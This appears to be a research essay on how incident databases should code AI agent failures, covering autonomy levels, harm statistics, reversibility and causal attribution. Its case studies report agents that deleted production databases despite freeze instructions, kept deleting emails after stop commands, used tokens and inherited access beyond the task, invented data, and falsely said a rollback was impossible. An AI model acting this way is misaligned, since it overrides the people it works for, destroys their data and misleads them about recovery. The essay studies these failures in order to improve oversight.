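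The finer levels capture differences that matter. The Carnegie Mellon study puts Replit's agent in the same band as a bot that answered questions on Reddit for about a week without anyone noticing. Replit's agent was working on a task for a user who was following its progress, and a confirmation step might have stopped it. Nobody appears to have been checking the bot's answers before it posted them. By AIR's definitions, the agent is semi-autonomous and the bot would probably be fully autonomous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their high band similarly combines users who approve a plan in advance with users who see only a summary afterward.

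On the other hand, each extra boundary between levels gives coders another place to disagree and leaves fewer incidents in each group. AIR's main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and only 25 of these are approval-gated. None of the 336 has its autonomy level marked unknown. That is surprising given how little information Wang and colleagues found in incident reports, and some labels may rest on what the coder knew about the product.

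Coders could keep most of the benefit by entering the most precise level that the source supports. If a report shows only that an agent took several actions alone, the entry could be "semi-autonomous or higher". Researchers could then merge levels when they need larger groups, but they would have to do so carefully, because the Carnegie Mellon definition counts cases where someone approves an agent's proposals as high autonomy. Only AIR's "assistant" level roughly matches "low", so combining AIR's first two levels would put those cases in the wrong band.

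### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

Among those 336 AIR records, realized harm occurred in 8% of the assistant cases, 8% of the approval-gated cases, 24% of the semi-autonomous cases and 54% of the fully autonomous cases. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from these shares that full autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as dangerous, because the four groups differ in how their events became public. Each cell below shows the number of records with realized harm out of the total.

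| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| **All** | **7 of 83** | **2 of 25** | **40 of 169** | **32 of 59** |

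Researchers supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records through disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone, but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. In the top two rows alone, the shares with realized harm are 6 of 7 (86%), 2 of 2 (100%), 40 of 52 (77%) and 30 of 33 (91%), so the share no longer rises steadily.

The mix also depends on who publishes. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the overall share with realized harm from 24% to 31%, with no change in how dangerous the agents are.

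One way to allow for the different mixes is direct standardization, which gives every autonomy level the same mix of disclosure classes:

standardized share = sum over the four classes of (class's share of all records × share with realized harm in that class at that level)

Kumar and colleagues did this for the full catalog of 487 records and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the same order of levels. These figures cover a wider population than the 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%, so they are not corrected versions of them. The full catalog also includes cases where a person acted on an AI's output and 44 records of physical systems that don't use generative AI, 43 of which involved realized harm.

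For a like-for-like comparison, the same method can be applied to the 336 records in the table. In-the-wild events make up 17% of them and safety failures 11%. Every approval-gated record in those two classes involved realized harm, and none did in the other two, so the standardized share for that level is 17% + 11% = 28%. The standardized shares for the four levels are 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Fully autonomous systems still have the highest share, but the gap is much smaller.

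Even this is fragile, because the approval-gated figure depends on two real events. If the one harmless in-the-wild assistant case had caused harm, the assistant figure would be 29% instead of 23%.

Standardization might also remove part of a real effect. If autonomous agents tend to cause harm before researchers can find and report their flaws, more of their records would be in-the-wild events because of their autonomy, and giving every autonomy level the same mix of records would hide that. AIR can't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely, because that would take data on how often people ran agents at each level, including the times when nothing went wrong.

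In the Carnegie Mellon study, Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their kinds of failure at both high and low autonomy, though dependency cases were almost all low. The biggest contrast was in failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop, with 54 of 60 cases at high autonomy. This partly follows from the definition of high autonomy, since people are absent for much of the task. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so some differences may come from newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

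Wang and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails, not whether it fails. Their data support the claim that it changes how agents fail. They found every kind of failure at both levels of autonomy, but this doesn't show that failures are equally common at both, and a lower level might still prevent many of them.

### Whether incident databases already record autonomy

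Wang and colleagues write that neither the AI Incident Database (AIID) nor AIAAIC records the autonomy level at which an agent ran. This seems to conflict with the AIID's own charts for the second edition of CSET's scheme, which include autonomy "at the time of the incident". In that scheme, a system at Autonomy1 operates without simultaneous human oversight, at Autonomy2 a person watches and can override it, and at Autonomy3 it only informs a person who decides. A lower number means more autonomy.

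The basic AIID record has no autonomy field, and CSET stopped adding its optional codes in 2024, a year before the Replit deletion. Wang and colleagues are therefore right about most of the agent incidents that interest them, which have no autonomy code, but their statement is too broad for the site as a whole. Kumar and colleagues more accurately describe the AIID's coverage as partial.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also has an autonomy field, but many records don't display it. In the listing for September 12–14, 2026, 6 of 17 records displayed a level. One of the six, about a settlement over Meta's social media recommendations, was coded as "human-out-of-the-loop". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an "autonomous decision" by the agent but displays no autonomy level. Someone using this field to find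 agent incidents could therefore retrieve the Meta record and miss the PocketOS one.

A language model fills in the OECD's autonomy field too, and the OECD's description of its method includes no reliability figure for that field. The MIT AI Risk Repository also lists autonomy as part of a national security assessment of AIID incidents. Of these sources, only the Carnegie Mellon study has a published kappa for autonomy.

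### Autonomy in the event, not the product

The schemes also differ in what the autonomy level describes. CSET's coders judge the system at the time of the incident, and Wang and colleagues use the role that people actually held at the moment of failure. AIR's rule is to code the authority the agent exercised in the event, not the product's advertised maximum. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) instead includes an optional entry for the system's "maximum autonomy level", with four values from "human support" to "human-out-of-the-loop". This most naturally refers to the most the system can do.

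The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) describes an option that lets Claude send Gmail messages without the user's approval. Suppose 100 confidential emails go to the wrong people, 90 with a user's approval and 10 without. If coders record the product's maximum autonomy, all 100 go in the highest category, and the codes don't show that approval failed to catch 90 of the mistakes. A software update can also change the maximum, so two identical mistakes, both approved by users, would get different codes if one happened the day before Anthropic released the option and the other the day after.

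Coding the intended setting can also mislead. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox to seek approval. The agent reportedly lost that instruction when it compressed its earlier context, then tried to delete her emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. She had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. A coder using the intended setting would label the agent approval-gated, but it was semi-autonomous during the incident. The failure was this difference between intended and actual autonomy, so a record should include both in separate fields.

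AIR's rule has a smaller weakness in that it uses the highest level of autonomy shown at any point in the event. In the Claude Code espionage campaign, Claude worked for hours between human decisions, so "semi-autonomous" would probably be the right code. But people approved the move from scanning to attack and chose which data to take. For long events, coders should judge autonomy at the action that caused the harm and mention any higher level in a note. In this campaign, they would then record that people decided what to steal.

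The product's maximum autonomy level can still be useful to a regulator who wants to know what a system could do, and it is often easier to find than the details of an incident. The maximum should have its own field, and coders should code the event's level as "unknown" if the sources don't establish it.

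## The Replit deletion and the coding of actions, permissions and reversibility

An autonomy level shows how independently an agent worked, but not what it did, whether it had permission, or whether the action could be undone. AIR codes Replit's coding agent as semi-autonomous, and the same label would fit an agent that deleted an unimportant test file. Replit and the founder whose data its agent deleted have published enough to fill in most of the missing detail.

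### The deletion and the recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to a news article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find it had erased all the records.

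Lemkin announced the deletion on X on July 18. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20, according to TechTarget. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database and called this unacceptable.

The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his July 19 post reporting that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that cover database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with the recovery, while the article quoted in the Spanish blog credits Replit. Both could be right if he used Replit's tool.

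The generated rationale in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless refers to "permanent data loss". The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is more accurate, because it mentions that the agent wrongly ruled out a rollback and delayed recovery. But it also refers to "significant data loss" and omits the data's eventual recovery. Neither record has a recovery field, which would have made the editor or the model check whether the data had been recovered.

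The deletion still counts as realized harm because Lemkin lost access to his data and spent time recovering it, but the size of the loss is unclear. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost around 100 hours of work and that Replit was to compensate him. But in SaaStr's account, "100+" is the number of hours he had spent building before the deletion. If the rollback restored most of that work, the loss was much smaller, so a coder should mark the figure as doubtful.

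### The agent's account of itself

Many of the most quoted details come from the agent's own messages. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and destroyed months of work, and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100 when he asked for a score. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) includes his question about whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent agreed that it had, but the question already contained the answer, as did Bernklau's question to Copilot about a conviction.

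When asked to explain an earlier action, a language model writes a plausible explanation based on the text available to it. If that text includes a log of its commands, it may accurately list what it ran. It has no comparable log of why it ran them, so "panicked" does not belong in a field for causes.

The agent's claim about the rollback was false. Its claim of "months of work" is doubtful because the app was nine days old, although some of the contact data may have been older. Lemkin had also caught the agent inventing data and reports. A coder can therefore treat an agent's statements about its own actions as leads to check against command logs or what people found afterward.

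Lemkin describes the false rollback claim as a lie, but he also lists a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Masad gave the same explanation. A coder should enter "false statement about recovery" and leave out the motive. The statement should have its own entry because it could have made a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known what he knows now.

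Masad confirmed the deletion and Lemkin reported the recovery, so these main facts don't depend on the agent's statements. The usual count of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies is less certain. Lemkin gives it too, but Tom's Hardware attributes it to the agent, so his figure may also come from the agent.

### A record of the deletion

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | Deleted the records in the live database | Lemkin and Replit |
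| Permission held | Could change and delete live data | Lemkin and Replit |
| Permission needed | Probably write access to test data only | Coder's judgment |
| Standing instruction | No changes without explicit permission | Lemkin, with the wording taken from the agent's messages |
| Last human input | The freeze instruction, time unknown | News report |
| Approval step | Requested in the chat, not enforced by the platform | Lemkin |
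| Attempt to stop it | None, because he found out afterward | Lemkin |
| Recovery | Data restored by rollback, reported on July 19 | Lemkin, with Replit confirming that it had backups |

Last human input is the least certain of the factual entries. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and a later message could have restarted the agent. Outsiders cannot tell how many actions the agent took between his last message and the deletion.

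The number of warnings about the freeze is also uncertain. SaaStr's account refers to eleven, in capital letters. In The Register, Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings follows a passage on a different fault, the agent's creation of a database of 4,000 fictional people. A coder can safely enter "repeated" for the instruction, but should leave out the number.

### What the agent was told and what it could do

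A software team can normally enforce a code freeze by having the system reject changes, but Lemkin's freeze was a message in a chat. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests, rather than a boundary it cannot cross. Lemkin found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and on July 20 the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted about the problem.

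"Code freeze bypassed" would therefore be a misleading entry, because it implies that a technical barrier failed. The accurate codes are "instruction not followed" and "technical barrier absent", and they have different remedies. A model that follows instructions more reliably would reduce the risk, but an agent without write access to live data can't delete it even if it misreads a prompt.

Replit chose the second remedy. At the time of the deletion, it used one database for previews, testing and production. Replit's *Development and production databases* now describes two, and the agent can read the production data but not change it. A coder who relied on this page for the July 2025 event would enter the wrong permission, so the permission field needs a date.

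The agent can still affect production data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, that change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user could approve one without understanding it. "Indirect, with user approval" would describe the agent's access to production data better than "none".

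The "permission needed" field records a judgment about the least access the agent needed to finish its task. This judgment is easy to make with hindsight, but it reveals excess access that the other fields don't capture. Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 case at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Unlike Replit, AWS had a barrier, a rule that two people must approve production changes. But Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

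### Degrees of reversibility

Reversibility is how fully someone can restore the state that existed before an action. A yes-or-no field leaves out most of the important details, so coders should record who can restore that state, how fast, at what cost and with what remaining loss. They should code recovery, meaning what people actually restored, separately. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, his data would have stayed lost even though it was recoverable.

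Whether an action is reversible can change with time. Someone who deletes a Replit production database today can ask support staff to recover it within seven days, after which the deletion is permanent. Rolling back to a saved state also discards every later change, including good ones.

Wang and colleagues point out that an undo function works only if the original action leaves intact whatever the reversal depends on. Replit's checkpoints are one way to ensure this. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes them as automatic snapshots that include code, files and connected databases. In three other cases, such protection was missing or it is unclear whether it existed.

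The first involves Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to seek approval. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her decision. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her main one, where it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop, and Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Because her messages failed but shutting down the process worked, a field for interruption should allow several attempts and record the result of each.

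Sources differ on the outcome. The AI Incident Database's record title states only that the agent "tried to delete" emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. Wang and colleagues call the deletion irreversible. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in a trash folder for 30 days, so a coder should look for evidence that the agent bypassed or emptied that folder before accepting that the deletion was irreversible.

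The evidence of permanent loss is better for Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Wang and colleagues report that while clearing a single project's cache, it ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. The action field would contain "deleted data" for both this case and Replit's, although Lemkin had his data back about a day after he announced the loss.

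In the third case, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking interface removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. This is again an agent's statement about its own action. Gym staff might have been able to put the member back, but that would have helped only before the class took place.

The waitlist case also complicates the permission fields. The booking system let the agent remove a stranger, but the agent's user had no right to authorize that. An approval step would not have solved the problem if the user had clicked "yes". The permission entry should therefore record both what the system allowed and whether the user had the right to authorize it.

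| Case | Who could restore it | How fast | Cost of restoring it | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin, using Replit's rollback | About a day after his first post | Some working time, amount disputed | No missing records reported |
| OpenClaw | Unknown, possibly Yue | Unknown | Unknown | More than 200 emails, if the deletion was permanent |
| Antigravity | Nobody, for most of the data | Not applicable to most of it | Largely failed recovery attempts | Most of the partition's contents |
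| Gym waitlist | Possibly the gym | Useful only before the class | Unknown | The stranger's place, unless the gym restored it |

Separate columns show who needs to act, and they avoid having to weigh a few hundred emails against a place in a gym class, as a single ranking would require. Lemkin could fix the problem himself once he knew how, whereas the gym member depended on other people and may not have known that an agent was involved.

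### Whether to keep fields that are mostly empty

Public sources rarely support this much detail. Kumar and colleagues coded tool access as unknown for all 487 records in AIR, and the sources for 390 of those records give no outcome for guardrails. They excluded reversibility, the agent's authority and the size of financial losses from their analysis because coverage of those fields was so poor. Wang and colleagues report that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC records how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed or whether anyone could undo the outcome.

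The figure for tool access probably reflects the coding as much as the sources. AIR includes the Replit deletion, and both Lemkin and Replit have described what the agent could reach. Even without such accounts, an agent that deletes a database must have had the access to do so. Coders can often infer this minimum from the action itself, even if they can't establish what else the agent could do. They could therefore answer a narrower question, such as "Could the agent change or delete what it damaged?", for many more incidents than a question about the agent's full permissions.

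Some of the gaps in reversibility also occur because there was no harm to reverse. Only 184 of AIR's records involve realized harm, and this explanation applies to most of the other 303, which include many demonstrations and reported flaws. Records with no harm to reverse should be coded "not applicable". Coding them "unknown", as if the sources had left out the information, would make the sources look less informative than they are.

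The best argument for dropping sparse fields is that people will misuse them. For example, only 97 of the 487 AIR records have a known guardrail outcome, so a failure rate based on those 97 could be far from the rate across all the records. Kumar and colleagues also note that sources seldom report controls that work, so the known cases probably overstate the failure rate.

Sparse fields also take time to code. At one minute per field, coding the Replit record's eight fields for every record in AIR would take about 65 hours, and most of the entries would be "unknown". Coding them only for the 184 records with realized harm would take about 25 hours.

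On balance, databases should keep these fields but use them mainly to find individual cases, as Kumar and colleagues recommend for their guardrail descriptions. An engineer designing a rollback feature can learn from ten well-documented deletions even if the other 477 records are blank. Editors should require entries for the action, the standing instruction and the recovery for every agent incident with realized harm, since a user can usually report all three. The remaining fields can be optional until companies publish logs or a court case reveals the details. Any chart based on a sparse field should show the number of unknowns beside the result. Editors should also recheck the recovery field after a few weeks, because first reports often appear before anyone knows whether the data can be restored.

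## The PocketOS deletion and the attribution of causes

Replit supplied both the agent and the database in Lemkin's case, so one company could fix most of what went wrong. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted a live database, but that case involved four companies: the one that trained the model, the one that built the coding tool, the one that hosted the data, and the business that lost it.

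### What the companies said

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24 he was using Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, also erased its backups.

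PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He blames Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements, and leaves the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's programming interface (API) handled it like any other script's. The token gave access to the whole account, more than the work required. But he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

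The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had issued a public statement. A coder should enter "no public statement found" with the date of the search, and not treat the companies' silence as agreement with Crane.

The accounts also conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the company has all its data back. The Deep Dive agrees that Railway restored the data from disaster backups on Sunday evening, but reports that a three-month gap remains. That gap matches the situation Crane described on Saturday, before Railway's recovery, so the article may have repeated an outdated detail. The safest entry is "Recovered, completeness disputed". The OECD record refers to a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours is how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote his post. By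 then his customers were already working again, with gaps in their data.

### What would have prevented the loss

Each candidate cause suggests a change that might have helped, some by stopping the deletion and others only by making it easier to reverse.

| Change | Deletion prevented? | Weekend disruption prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Probably, but so would a rerun of the same one | Probably |
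| Stricter scaffold | Yes, if it had blocked the command | Yes |
| Token limited to domain settings | Yes | Yes |
| Recent backups that PocketOS could restore itself | No | Mostly |
| Approval by a person at Railway | Yes, if the person had noticed the mistake | Yes |
| 48-hour delay in the API | No, but PocketOS could have canceled it | Mostly |

A different model would probably have prevented this loss, but that is weak evidence that the choice of model mattered. Suppose Opus 4.6 deletes a volume in 1 of every 1,000 situations like this one. A worse model that did so twice as often would still have left the database alone 99.8% of the time. Finding out whether the choice mattered would require running several models many times from the same starting point and comparing how often each deletes the volume. Crane points out that he was using Anthropic's flagship. That fairly answers the suggestion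 that he should have paid for a better model, but it doesn't show that all models would behave alike.

The scaffold here is Cursor's code around the model. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy production environments. Nobody has published PocketOS's settings, so it is unclear whether those guardrails were off, or were on and failed. The agent later quoted two rules that it said it had broken. One was never to guess, which is too general to rule out any particular command. The other prohibited destructive git commands, which change a project's version history, so it did not cover deleting a storage volume. A rule against deleting data might have helped, but it would have been an instruction that the agent could still break.

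Abdelwahab's claim that the right kind of token existed is doubtful. Railway's narrower tokens limit where they work, such as to one project or one environment, but Crane had created his token to add and remove web domains, so he needed to limit what it could do. If those domains belonged to the live service, a token for that project's production environment might still have been able to delete the database. The Daily WTF's writer, who does not use Railway, tried creating a project token and saw no option to narrow it. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

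Crane wants an approval step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent that calls the API could supply the name, so approval through a separate channel that it can't reach would be safer. Railway chose a delay instead. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour undo period as those in the dashboard. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour delay would probably have given him enough time to stop it.

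### Why several answers can be true at once

A loss like this one requires several things to go wrong together:

chance of loss = chance the agent attempts a deletion × chance the token allows it × chance the API deletes at once × chance there is no usable backup

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and attempt 1,000 mistaken deletions. Tokens allow half of them, the API carries those out immediately, and 40% of the affected customers have no usable backup, which makes 200 losses. Fixing any one of the four steps completely would prevent all 200, so under a but-for test each step is a cause of every loss. Crediting each step with the losses that fixing it would prevent gives a total of 800, four times the real number. A coder therefore can't assign the causes percentage shares that add up to 100.

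Halving any one of the four chances would halve the losses, so the formula doesn't show which step matters most. The best step to fix is the one someone can improve most easily and reliably. Railway could add a delay for all its customers at once, whereas each customer would have to find and replace its own tokens.

A single "responsible party" field would lose nearly all of this. A coder who read only Crane's post might enter Cursor or Railway, and one who read only Abdelwahab's might enter the agent or PocketOS. The machine-assigned MIT codes for *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database give "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the risk. The OECD's generated rationale likewise attributes the harm to the agent's decision. Hoffmann warns that focusing only on models could neglect harms from integration and failures of human oversight, and this case has elements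 of both. The delay that Railway added would protect customers from a carelessly written script just as well as from an agent.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed way to analyze an agent's behavior. They adapted it from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and they sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how companies built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffold.
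- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term for analysis and do not assume that agents think like people.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors help produce them, so it makes sense to start with the final command and work backward.

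The command was valid and did what it was written to do, so there is no sign of an error in action execution. The error is more likely to have been in the agent's decision to run it. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent could have asked about the mismatch instead. This fits what Ezell and colleagues call insufficient consideration of alternatives.

The agent may also have misunderstood what it was deleting. It told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but the agent gave it after the event, and Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on it. An observation error, such as overlooking a label on the volume, is also possible. Without the agent's earlier output, a coder should mark both the misunderstanding and the observation error as suspected.

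Excessive tool access is a well-established contextual factor because both sides describe the token. The immediate deletion is another contextual factor because it is a property of the tool. Possible system factors are Cursor's narrow rule about git commands and a scaffold that let the command through. Training could have made the agent too ready to fix problems by itself, but there is no public evidence about this.

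The backups are harder to classify because they had no part in the agent's choice but largely determined how much harm followed. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has a level for organizational influences, where PocketOS's reliance on a three-month-old external backup would fit well. The three groups in their own framework have no obvious equivalent, so databases that adopt it should code recovery and the deployer's practices separately.

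### The evidence needed to test each explanation

Ezell and colleagues match these factors to three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. The table applies this matching to PocketOS.

| Possible cause | Information needed | Public here? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The user's prompts | No |
| Confusion between staging and production | Reasoning and tool output from before the command | No, only the later explanation |
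| Poor choice of action | Reasoning and the full sequence of actions | Partly, the final command |
| Guardrails off or ineffective | Scaffold logs, Cursor version and settings | No, only general documentation |
| Rules too narrow | Full system prompt and project rules | Partly, two rules quoted by the agent |
| Training | Training records, and access to the same model version for reruns | Partly, the model's name |
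| Excessive access | The token's permissions and where the agent found it | Yes |
| Immediate deletion | API documentation and the volume's state before and after | Mostly, confirmed by Railway |

The public evidence is much better for the tools than for the agent. Railway explained its API in detail and has since changed it, while Cursor and Anthropic had published nothing about the event. This could bias the coding, because a coder who entered only established causes would list Railway's faults and leave out any that Cursor or Anthropic might have. Marking the other possible causes "untested" avoids this.

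Some of the missing evidence may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days and, by agreement, stored none for some approved customers. An investigator who waited for a lawsuit could find the most useful logs deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. Incident reports could then include redacted extracts, since full logs often contain private data.

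### Fields for each party's role

Incident 1469 lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Cursor is Anysphere's product, so a count of developers would include Anysphere twice. Railway's API and volumes appear only among the implicated systems, so a search for organizations would miss Railway.

Separate fields would make the roles clear. The table also fills them in for the December 2025 AWS outage involving Amazon's Kiro agent.

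| Field | PocketOS | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer and version | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown |
| Model provider | Unknown | Unknown |
| Application and builder | Cursor, Anysphere | Kiro, Amazon |
| Deployment surface | Coding tool | Coding tool, used internally |
| Deployer | PocketOS | AWS |
| Configuration | Project safety rules, account-wide token within reach, other settings unknown | Misconfigured role, agent reportedly working without human intervention |
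| Connected service | Railway | AWS |

The provider is the company that runs the model for the application, and it may be a cloud company instead of the developer. The provider needs its own field because it may hold the logs. If someone has modified an open-weight model, the base model and the modified version need separate entries.

Coders will probably have to leave the configuration field incomplete more often than any other. It is still worth having because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how people set it up. Without this field, someone comparing Cursor incidents could blame the product for a difference caused by its users' settings.

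### Involvement, contribution and legal responsibility

The role fields establish only involvement, meaning that a party's people or systems were part of the event. Causal contribution is the stronger claim that a different choice by that party would have prevented or reduced the harm.

| Party | Causal contribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unresolved | No comparison with other models |
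| Anysphere | Probable | Cursor let the command through, but its settings are unknown |
| Railway | Established | It confirmed the immediate deletion and has added a delay |
| PocketOS | Established | It kept the token in a readable file and had no recent external backup |

Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes. That may be a good reason to blame him less, but it doesn't change the causal entry, because the deletion depended on the token being there whether or not he knew what it could do. Railway also warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane describes the warning as buried.

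Legal responsibility is a separate question that depends on contracts, duties and what each party could reasonably have foreseen. Crane has contacted lawyers and Railway has introduced a new delay, but neither action is a finding or admission of liability. The legal field should stay at "no finding" for all four until a court or regulator makes a finding, and a settlement should have its own value.

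### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

The claim that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment comes from a Financial Times report, summarized by GeekWire, that cited four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

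Amazon is right that the misconfigured role was a cause, since Kiro could not have made the change without that access. The agent's choice may also have been a cause, because an engineer with the same access might have fixed the bug without deleting anything. In its statement, Amazon did not address the newspaper's central claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

The single-party field fails differently here. "Amazon" would be a correct entry, since Amazon built the agent, deployed it and ran the affected service, but it would hide the dispute over whether Kiro or Amazon's engineers caused the incident. Amazon's explanation, "user error", places the cause with its engineers. The company has a commercial interest in that distinction because it also sells agentic tools to its cloud customers. Coders should record the explanation as Amazon's position, next to the agent's reported behavior.

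Accounts of the safeguards appear to conflict. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a two-person approval rule. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that peer review was not mandatory at the time, and Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterward. Both could be true if the rule covered engineers' ordinary changes but not the role Kiro inherited. Until AWS explains the discrepancy, a coder can't tell whether the safeguard failed or was absent, and should enter "unknown" with a note.

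The number of incidents is also in dispute. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is partly about which division it belonged to. A database would count two Amazon incidents if it recorded only the parent company, but one AWS incident if it recorded the division.

### Responsible entities across 202 incidents

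*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* let coders name several responsible entities per incident. Two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC, using seven categories of entity. The largest category was AI developers and their affiliated partners. The other six were AI algorithms, malicious people, users who misinterpreted output, organizations that adopted AI, government bodies that adopted it, and organizations that hold large datasets.

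The researchers coded causes separately, and an incident could have more than one:

| Type of cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational | 117 | 58% |
| Human | 69 | 34% |
| AI technical | 25 | 12% |
| AI developer | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |

Another 15 incidents had no information about the cause. The five totals for the remaining 187 incidents add up to 229, so at most 42 of these incidents (22%) had more than one type of cause. The equivalent maximum was 8% in the study of 499 generative AI incidents, where coders looked for the issue that contributed most directly. Differences between the incidents may explain part of the gap, but asking for every cause probably contributed too.

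Developers are the most common responsible entity even though "AI developer" causes account for only 5% of incidents. This is possible because many developer failures, such as using people's data without their consent, count as organizational causes. A reader who saw only the table could easily conclude that developers were rarely at fault.

Most of the study's "responsible" labels are closer to causal contribution, and the term can't mean legally liable either. Only 74 incidents led to any sanction or correction, even counting investigations and voluntary fixes, but the researchers assigned responsibility far more widely. They also listed algorithms as responsible entities, and nobody can sue or fine an algorithm. A database that imported these labels should rename the field.

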